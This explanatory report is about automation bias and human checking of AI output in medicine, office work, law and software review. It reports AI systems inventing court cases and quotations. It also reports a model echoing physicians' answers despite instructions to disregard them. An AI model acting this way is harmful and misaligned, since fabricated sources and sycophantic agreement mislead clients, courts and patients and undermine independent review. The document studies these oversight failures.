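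Answering first did not take physicians much longer. They spent 688 seconds on a case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. They made this comparison only after the trial, but it may better show how much time the procedure adds when people follow it.

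The trial also revealed a fault in the doctor-first procedure. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, tended to agree with them. A nurse's check of a dose is similarly less independent if a colleague has just read the dose out to her. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer.

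Software could prevent this by sending the model only the facts of the case and withholding its answer until the physician has recorded her own. Neither would then influence the other's first answer, and the physician could spend her time on the points where they disagree. She might still defer to a wrong suggestion at that stage, as some of the dermatology physicians did.

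## Office staff and consultants using AI assistants

Office staff use AI assistants to summarise documents, analyse figures and draft reports, and must then decide how much of the result to check. European law already requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy. A separate duty to design AI systems for human oversight covers fewer systems and starts in December 2027 at the earliest. In a large experiment, management consultants with an AI assistant answered a difficult case wrongly more often than those without one, and a short training overview did not help. Warnings and compulsory pauses can make people accept fewer wrong answers, but warnings may also make them doubt right ones. Most of the evidence comes from people without professional expertise in the task.

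### Two duties in the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally required organisations that supply AI systems (providers) or use them at work (deployers) to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls the new version an "obligation of means", so an employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a result.

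Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also allow those people to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

| | Article 4 | Article 14 |
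|---|---|---|
| Main kind of measure | Education | Design |
| Systems covered | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 (weaker version from 27 July 2026) | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |

Article 4 alone will usually cover an employee who drafts memos with a general assistant. Even after 2027, Article 14 will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that national authorities were due to start supervising Article 4 on 3 August 2026. If they started then, they have enforced only the weaker version of it.

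Article 14 doesn't specify how a system should keep people aware of automation bias. It could be done through education, such as a page in the manual, or through design, such as a screen that shows the evidence next to each recommendation. Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness helps somewhat but is far from a complete remedy.

The article sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in areas such as policing or border control. Nurses in the Australian children's hospital almost never performed this kind of independent double check, so the requirement that people check separately may be the hardest part of the rule to enforce.

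### The consulting-firm experiment

In the best-known test of AI training for office work, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, describes a boundary between tasks that AI does well and those it does badly. They call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on different sides.

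The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts. On product-development tasks that GPT-4 did well, the consultants who used it produced much higher-quality work. Another group of consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

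| Group | Correct answers on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and training overview | 60% |

The overview may have done harm, but the figures don't establish this. If each group had about 125 people, the standard error of the difference between the two AI groups would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 125 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 125) ≈ 0.06.

The true effect of the overview could then plausibly range from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of two. But a large benefit is very unlikely, and that needs explaining.

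The most likely reason is the content of the training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier studies of AI errors, classifies it as prompt engineering training, which teaches people to get fuller and better-organised answers from the system. When the system has misread the case, a better prompt may only make the wrong advice more convincing.

A general warning doesn't seem to have been enough either. Boston Consulting Group's article about the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, says that participants who had been told the tool could be wrong still did not challenge its output. They did not know that this case contained an error. The engineering students in Berlin became more careful after their aid had failed during practice. A comparable course for consultants would have them solve a case with GPT-4, discover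 that its recommendation was wrong, and find the interview note it had missed. The experiment did not test that kind of training.

Newer models might well solve the brand case, so the 70% and 60% are weak evidence of how often today's assistants mislead consultants. The experiment is still worth remembering because its participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, which is rare in this research.

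### Literacy courses, warnings and descriptions of failures

Many evaluations of AI literacy training measure what people know or how they rate themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which participants acted as a language model in training. Those who took the course averaged 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in the control group, and the largest gain was in data literacy. The study was mainly about persuasion, but scores for recognising when AI was trying to persuade them were 5.53 with the course and 5.42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

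An employer could truthfully report that this course improved AI literacy, and the course might count as one of the measures that Article 4 requires. But as in the hospital project on falls, a higher score doesn't show that people will work differently, for example by noticing a wrong total in a budget.

Bo, Wan and Anderson measured how people respond to wrong answers from a language model in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), a randomised experiment with 400 online participants. They answered questions from the American law-school admission test, or estimated quantities in pictures, and then saw the model's advice. Some advice came with a disclaimer that the model could be wrong, some had doubtful passages highlighted, and some left participants to work out the final answer. These changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but in general they did not help people follow the right advice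 and reject the wrong. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model's advice.

More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told participants which kinds of item an AI system tended to get wrong, in tasks that included spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images. These descriptions helped people identify the system's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. The descriptions resemble a lesson, but people had them during the task, so they also served as prompts. Writing them requires knowing where the system fails, which is feasible for a tool that sorts satellite images but much harder for a general assistant that may be used to summarise contracts and build spreadsheets.

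### Less trust or better judgment

Like the traffic lights for doctors, a disclaimer should be judged by separate results for right and wrong advice, because it may just make people reject more of both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both results. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants saw it in interfaces that gave different amounts of detail. The table covers two of these interfaces, labeled C1 and C4 in the paper. The last row is a calculation that assumes people who rejected wrong advice then reached the right decision.

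| | C1 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants using C1 followed the AI less often, both when its advice was wrong and when it was correct. The researchers conclude that the interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. In the bell-curve model used earlier for baggage screening, right and wrong advice were only about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations apart for these participants, compared with three for the inspector in that example.

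Anyone who had followed every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time, so participants lowered their own scores by rejecting as much as they did. But total accuracy is the wrong measure if some mistakes cost more than others. For every 100 decisions, C4 led people to accept 7.2 more correct answers and 2.1 more wrong ones. C1 would therefore be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than

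7.2 / 2.1 ≈ 3.4

times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be true of a tax return, but probably not of a list of ideas for the office party. If the advice were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved in the same way, the ratio would have to be about 22. An organisation whose assistant is usually right thus needs a strong reason to make staff more suspicious of everything it produces.

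### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 online participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

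All of these designs gave people a reason or an opportunity to think about the meal for themselves. Participants who used them accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately received a suggestion and an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the staff who most need prompting to think may benefit least.

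Later research gives less reason to expect that answering before seeing the AI's advice will help much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, participants decided in stages, typically answering alone and then reconsidering after they saw the advice. Researchers use this procedure to see who changes their mind, but it also means that much of the overreliance they recorded came from people who had already answered. The doctors who gave up correct diagnoses after seeing an AI's wrong answer had also answered first.

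*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people dropped their first choice for an AI's answer. When the AI's answer was wrong, differed from their first choice and came with a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time. They switched only 51.0% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, though that figure covers all types of explanation. As with the doctors, people might have deferred even more if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

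Someone who writes a ten-page report herself before seeing an assistant's draft loses most of the time the assistant would have saved. She could instead write down the main finding or total she expects, which takes a few seconds and gives her something to compare with the draft. But if the software requires an answer every time, staff in a hurry will probably type anything to get past the box, much as nurses found ways round the barcode scanner.

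### Explanations and highlighting

Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, according to Welzel and Vincent's summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). Language models can write plausible reasons for wrong answers, so an explanation may not help people catch a mistake, even though a bad argument should be easier to spot than a bad conclusion.

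The effect may depend on what the reader already knows. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion as a simple label, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and Prolific participants 75.5%. With written reasoning, the groups no longer differed significantly. The reasoning may have cancelled the advantage of experience, but a non-significant difference can't establish that. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on overreliance. For both groups combined, people did worse with a wrong suggestion in any format than with no suggestion.

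Experience with AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who had used AI before switched to a wrong suggestion most often when they saw bar charts, in 59.0% of cases. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched slightly less often than novices (47.1% against 51.0%). They had chosen to use AI and weren't randomly assigned to training, so the comparison can't show what effect a course would have.

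Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested a reason why studies of explanations disagree. As Welzel and Vincent describe this view, people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task and the benefit of getting it right. An explanation would then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile. Suppose an assistant says a supply contract ends in March. A paragraph on how it interpreted the renewal terms gives the reader more to read but nothing to check the date against. If the assistant shows the clause containing the date, the reader can check the answer in seconds.

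The wording of an answer can also act as a cue. In a separate study, Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the exact phrase. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models still have trouble estimating their own uncertainty reliably. If a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the phrase is no more informative than Skitka's "Verify".

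### Putting the evidence on the screen

A link to a source lets readers check a claim directly. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they listed sources. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants opened one or more of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. If links helped only when people read the sources, they could have helped with at most about 28% of the answers. Warren and colleagues suspect that the links helped partly because they looked credible. The researchers had chosen the sources for their quality, whereas an ordinary assistant may link to a poor source, or to a good one that doesn't support its claim.

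Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) to each judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with five minutes per claim. The workers could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, the workers chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

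Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, though they went back to it if the explanation seemed weak. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the material that would expose a mistake. But what people call useful shows only indirectly how well they check. Paid participants with five minutes for each claim may also read more than an office worker with a deadline.

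In the pilot study, people who had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the task because they wanted to study the use of AI. An employer might consider this behaviour ideal for a short document, but reading all 300 pages of a long one would defeat the purpose of having an assistant summarise it.

Another option is to show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for food scientists, who might ask whether a food is bad for a disease. The answers draw on a database of facts taken from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The researchers tested an early version with five graduate students, showing the answer beside tables of the evidence and introducing errors into the process. Some students fixated on the answer or trusted the tables too readily. The redesigned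 version shows the retrieved evidence first and lets users trace each fact to a sentence in the original paper, remove a bad match and regenerate the answer.

Six people with food-science experience then used the new version, examining the evidence before revealing the answer and tracing discrepancies to their source. Because the study was small and had no comparison group, it shows that the design is usable but not that it catches more errors. It also identifies a limit that applies to any display of sources. Users cannot notice that a fact is missing if it is absent from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Consultants who know a client's business could spot such a gap, which is a good reason to give the review to someone who knows the subject.

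### From online tasks to office work

Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved people's use of AI advice in seven of the studies they reviewed, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. The count doesn't reflect the size or quality of each study, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, but the mixed results are a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking change to the screen will help.

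Novices in an online experiment may check less than professionals because they lack knowledge and have little to lose, or more because checking is their whole task and nobody is waiting for the result. The tutors' results suggest that professional experience helps somewhat, but tutoring is only one occupation. Another problem with online samples is that some participants use their own AI tools. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 Prolific participants for using outside tools, and cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers use language models for writing tasks.

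In most of these experiments, participants also give a single answer that is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct. A report may have nine accurate pages and a false sales figure on the tenth, so whether someone accepts or rejects the whole report is a poor measure of how well they checked it. Welzel and Vincent studied writing and found that people who saw an AI's text wrote text more similar to it. But they had removed misleading content from the suggestions, so their study doesn't show whether people would have copied errors.

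### Testing a course and a redesign together

Skitka's experiment with students varied both the briefing and whether a "Verify" prompt appeared. None of the newer experiments on AI assistants described above randomised both a course and a change to the screen. The Lahore trial of traffic lights came close, but all its doctors had taken the course.

An employer with enough staff could run the missing test by forming four groups at random: one with neither measure, one with a course, one with evidence displayed beside each answer, and one with both. Everyone would review the same documents, some of which contained planted errors. Suppose that staff found 40% of the errors with neither measure, 50% after the course, 55% with the evidence display and 75% with both. The two measures would then add 35 points together, ten more than the sum of their separate effects:

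(75 − 40) − (50 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 10 points.

A result like this would make sense if the course taught people how to use the evidence. The combined gain could also be smaller than the sum of the separate gains if both measures caught the same easy mistakes.

This extra effect, called an interaction, is harder to estimate than the effect of the course or the evidence display alone. The average effect of the course is the mean of its effect among staff who have the display and its effect among those who don't. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, so with groups of equal size its standard error is twice as large. The employer would need four times as many people to estimate it as precisely.

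## Lawyers checking citations written by AI

A legal brief cites earlier court decisions to support its argument. When an AI system has written the brief, a lawyer can usually look up a cited decision in a minute or two to check that it exists. Lawyers have long had a duty to do this, and judges publicly punish those who don't, but courts still keep finding invented cases. Some of these lawyers did not know that AI could invent a case, but others knew and still didn't check, sometimes after a judge had warned them. Courts have mostly responded with fines, courses and certification rules, which do little about deadlines or how lawyers draft.

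### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented. In June 2026 it had 1,600 entries from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal-software vendor. The table adds earlier counts from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

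| Date | Entries | Added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list was still growing by about five entries a day in the autumn of 2026. Yet *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of court cases involving AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of that year. Both can be true if Charlotin adds some decisions long after the courts issue them, or if the scholar counted differently.

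Neither figure shows how often lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them. It also relies partly on the public to send in cases, so publicity can increase the count.

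In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee identifies 38 British decisions involving invented material and treats that number as a minimum. People representing themselves were responsible in 21 of them, and lawyers in ten.

An error rate also requires the number of briefs that people wrote with AI, which nobody knows. Suppose that lawyers file 100,000 such briefs in one year, that 1% contain a fake citation, and that courts notice a fifth of those. The database gains

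100,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 200 entries.

If lawyers file 300,000 the next year, only 0.5% contain a fake, and courts notice two fifths, it gains

300,000 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 600 entries.

The number of new entries has tripled even though lawyers have become twice as reliable. It is also hard to compare AI systems by their number of entries. Most entries involve mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT, but this may partly reflect how many people use them.

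### Fourteen invented cases in one brief

Court records are more useful for finding out why a lawyer missed a check. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes a brief that the lawyer Steven Feldman filed in New York in June 2025. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant spotted most of the fakes, as well as eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief, and Feldman responded by asking him to check the next draft.

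Feldman said that he had lost access to one legal research service and could not afford another. When he had time, he used the free terminals at a bar association library, but for this brief he "didn't have the time". He said he had AI programs review the brief three times instead, and that these reviews introduced the errors. He admitted that he never checked all the citations himself.

Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but did not believe the lawyer's account of the review, so his word is the only evidence that the three rounds took place. If they did, he was relying on software to check software without looking at the result.

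A lack of time doesn't explain much here either. If Feldman had looked up ten of the 60 citations at random, the probability of missing all 14 fakes would have been

(46/60) × (45/59) × … × (37/51) ≈ 0.05.

Ten quick searches would therefore have had a 95% chance of revealing that something was badly wrong. But sampling can't replace a full check, because if only one of the 60 had been fake, ten searches would have had a 17% chance of finding it.

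Feldman knew the risk of using AI by July at the latest, when Failla ordered him to explain himself. His written explanation misquoted *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision in which a judge punished lawyers for citing invented cases. The words he quoted came from a law firm's web article about the decision. In August he submitted another brief with a nonexistent case, although one of his earlier letters contained the correct citation. Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client by default.

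Few lawyers persist like this, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary lawyer would respond to a warning. But it shows that a lawyer can know the rule, know that a judge is watching, and still not check the citations.

### Errors sent back to the AI

A Louisiana case from May 2026 involved something closer to an ordinary mistake. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a motion that a lawyer had written with Claude, an AI chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

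The clerk's check worked, but the lawyer then replaced the draft it covered. Claude's revision needed checking as much as the first draft did. The lawyer said he had believed the output was accurate, so part of the problem was a gap in his knowledge, which a course might help with. A simpler remedy would be a rule that the clerk must check the whole document again after an AI system makes any change.

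This lawyer had just seen the AI fail, but may have thought Claude had now fixed the first errors. That might explain why the lawyer was less cautious than the Berlin experiments would suggest. The students in those experiments found out that a wrong diagnosis had left the fault unrepaired.

### A large firm with a policy

From June 2023, the American law firm Gordon Rees required staff to verify anything AI produced before using it outside the firm. Two years later, one of its lawyers filed a motion containing invented quotations and citations in a hospital's bankruptcy case. *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc* (2025), a decision of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, describes what went wrong.

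The lawyer had taken the case to help a friend. She had little experience of bankruptcy law and no time to learn it, and she was going through serious personal difficulties. She did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group. She normally checked citations in Westlaw, a legal database, but did not do so for this motion. When the judge asked whether anyone had used AI to prepare it, she said no, which she later admitted was false.

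She therefore knew how to check citations and had the means to do it. The course she needed most was probably bankruptcy law, but turning to a colleague who already knew it would have been quicker.

Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the problem would not have occurred if the lawyer had followed the firm's policy. That is true, but the firm had left each lawyer to follow it unprompted. It had no record that she had acknowledged the policy, and she did not remember everything in the firm's handbook. The firm described AI training only after the failure, so the case is evidence about a written policy rather than training. Gordon Rees also cited a similar Alabama case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which lawyers filed five citations invented by ChatGPT even though their firm had had a policy since 2023.

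In September 2025 Gordon Rees adopted a separate rule on citations. Before filing, a lawyer must check that every cited case is still good law and says what the brief claims, or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so. The firm held a training session at its partners' retreat and planned more in its offices. It also assigned a partner to every case that the lawyer responsible for the hallucinated citations had been handling alone. According to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*, the judge decided the firm had acted reasonably and did not penalise it further. He did order it to confirm that its lawyers had received the policies and his opinion.

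The extra partner is the largest change to how the work gets done, but it covers only one lawyer's cases. The new rule is more specific than the old policy and makes somebody responsible for each check. It still depends on lawyers reporting their checks truthfully, and a signed acknowledgement shows only that someone received the policy.

The firm also audited the lawyer's past work. It listed about 2,700 documents she had prepared, picked out the court filings with legal citations, and looked up the citations in Westlaw. It found one other case with material invented by AI, which someone had already pointed out to the court. Applying the same procedure to a random sample of lawyers would give the error rate, which Charlotin's database can't provide.

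### Six responses

Courts and firms have tried or proposed six main responses. The last column covers only what the court documents and reports in this section measure.

| Response | Cause of failure it addresses | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory course | Not knowing that AI invents cases | Proof of attendance, but no later error rate |
| Fine or other penalty | Deciding that the check isn't worth the effort | A reported fall in cases in mid-2026, cause unknown |
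| Signed certification | Not realising, or ignoring, what a signature covers | No before-and-after figures |
| Disclosure of AI use | None directly, though it tells others to look harder | No before-and-after figures |
| Citation-checking software | Lack of time or database access, and slips | Error rates for AI research tools, but not for checkers |
| Second reader | Slips and misplaced confidence | Individual successes and failures |

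### Courses for lawyers

Some lawyers clearly needed a course on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* describes a lawyer with 40 years of experience who was "shocked" to learn that AI could produce false information. He blamed his fake citations on haste and a naive understanding of the technology, and a course addresses only the naive understanding.

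In other cases, knowing that AI can invent sources was not enough to prevent mistakes. A lawyer in Mississippi apologised in January 2026 and testified that she had not known AI could do this. Two months later she cited more invented sources in a filing to another court, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). By then she knew the main thing an introductory course would have taught her. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes a Louisiana lawyer who did not verify sources from Google's Gemini, although he told the judge he knew that such tools could invent material.

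Judges can order lawyers to change how they work as well as to get training. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in Maine, Judge Stacey Neumann told a lawyer who had misused AI to take a course on it and to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat. The procedures are more likely than the course to help when the lawyer is in a hurry, provided they include more than a reminder to be careful.

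### Certification and disclosure

Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing states that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) is more specific. From 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, including a litigant without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A court can penalize a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

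The new wording leaves little room to argue about what a reasonable inquiry involves. But a signer makes the representation by filing the document, so the rule adds no step that requires her to open a case. A filed document, like a completed surgical checklist, doesn't show that anyone performed the check. A court could instead set up its filing website to reject a document unless the filer provides a link to each cited decision. This would be a forcing function, though it would have to allow for decisions that aren't online.

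Several local courts in Florida had gone further and required people to disclose whether they had used AI. The state's Supreme Court ended those requirements when it changed the rule. It called them reasonable but wanted one statewide standard, so its decision isn't evidence that disclosure had failed.

Disclosure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on honesty. The lawyer in the hospital bankruptcy denied using AI even when a judge asked her directly. In another case, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 partly because she had not been forthcoming about a brief written largely by AI. Second, disclosure will become less useful as AI becomes part of ordinary research software. If nearly every filing carries a disclosure, judges can no longer use it to decide which filings to examine closely.

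### Software and second readers

A citation checker looks up each citation in a database of real decisions, so it has independent evidence that a second chatbot may lack when asked whether a case is genuine. A checker could also have helped Feldman, who said he lacked time and access. Charlotin offers one called Pelaikan, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem he publicises through his database, although anyone can read the court decisions behind the entries.

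Lee thinks such tools may help catch obvious fabrications but doubts that the problem has an easy technical fix. Software can confirm that a case exists and search it for a quotation, but judging whether the case supports the argument is much harder. Even AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering had error rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better. A checker could also cause automation bias if lawyers see that every citation exists and stop reading the cases.

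A second reader can also judge the argument, if she has time to read it. In another Louisiana case, a lawyer drafted a filing with ChatGPT and a Westlaw AI tool, then shared it with a lawyer at a second firm. The planned review did not happen because of a trip without phone service and a lack of time. According to Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu*, both firms still signed off on the document, which cited nonexistent cases.

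Putting more lawyers' names on a filing doesn't necessarily mean more people have checked it. Judge Barbier (2026), in *Gentry v. Thompson*, called in four lawyers for the city of New Orleans over a brief with nine invented citations. A second lawyer, like the second nurse in a double check, adds most when she looks up the cases herself instead of relying on the first lawyer's assurance. A firm can make this easier by requiring the drafter to attach the decisions, with the relevant passages marked, and by setting an internal deadline a day before the court's.

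### Penalties and deadlines

There is a good case for holding lawyers personally responsible, because they choose whether to use AI, sign the result, and can leave out any case they can't verify. When they don't check, others have to. Gordon Rees paid $55,721 to cover its opponents' legal fees, and the judge had also checked the citations himself. Penalties can compensate the people who did that work and protect future clients, even if they deter nobody.

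Penalties may also deter more than the court records suggest. Feldman repeated his errors after a judge's written warnings, and the lawyer in Mississippi repeated hers after a court hearing, but a lawyer who reads about such cases and starts checking every citation will never appear in the database. Penalties could explain the reported fall in cases during 2026, but so could better AI systems or wider use of citation checkers.

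Fines alone are probably too small and too rare to change the calculation for a lawyer under pressure. Suppose that a full check takes $600 worth of her time, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fake, that courts catch one fake in five, and that the fine is $5,000. The expected fine for skipping the check is

0.05 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $50.

Most of the deterrence has to come from the damage to a lawyer's career, which can be severe. Two of the New Orleans lawyers resigned, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*. But that risk only deters lawyers who think about it before filing, and a lawyer finishing a brief late at night may not.

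Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP that time pressure is no excuse and that lawyers should "just do your job and read the cases". A judge setting a penalty may only need to decide whether the lawyer had an excuse, but a firm that wants fewer fake citations also has to address the causes, and Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure is one of them. A fine gives other lawyers a reason to make time for checking, but it doesn't extend their deadlines or give them a colleague who knows the subject.

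Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after his court issued an order containing a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people. The judge's court said that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone onto the public record. The court's staff had every reason to know the rule about checking citations, but its procedure for issuing orders let an unchecked draft through.

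## Software engineers reviewing AI-written code and agents' requests

Software teams usually have a second engineer approve a change before it is added to the product. Engineers who work with an AI agent may also have to approve its individual actions, such as deleting a file. AI has greatly increased the number of both kinds of request. At one company where developers doubled their output, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. In a test by the maker of a coding agent, people stopped only 14% of planted dangerous commands. Companies have mostly responded by limiting what agents can access and letting software do more of the checking. The most favourable figures come from a company that sells the software. There is hardly any evidence on whether training would help.

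### How code review works

An engineer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, a page that shows the lines she has added and removed. A colleague reads them, asks for any corrections, and approves the request. The engineer can then merge the change into the shared code. Many teams set their software to block a merge until someone has approved it. This is a forcing function, but like a compulsory checklist it forces only the sign-off, so a colleague can approve 500 lines without reading any of them.

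Reviewers can keep up as long as code takes much longer to write than to read. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week writing code, and each change takes five hours to write and half an hour for a colleague to review. The team produces ten changes a week, which take five hours to review. If AI reduces the writing time to one hour per change, the team produces 50 changes in the same 50 hours, and they take 25 hours to review.

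### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

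| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

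The shares in the table make reviewers look less diligent than they were. Compared with before, the average reviewer commented on

(0.21 × 3.1) / (0.39 × 1.5) ≈ 1.1

times as many pull requests. The researchers' own count for the median reviewer was flat, at about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about as much careful reading as before and waved through much of the rest. A comment is only a rough sign of care, since an engineer can read closely and find nothing to say. But the number of changes with no human review at all rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large.

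Careful reviews also became slower. Among pull requests that drew human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and still 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than similar-sized requests by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a much larger set of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds.

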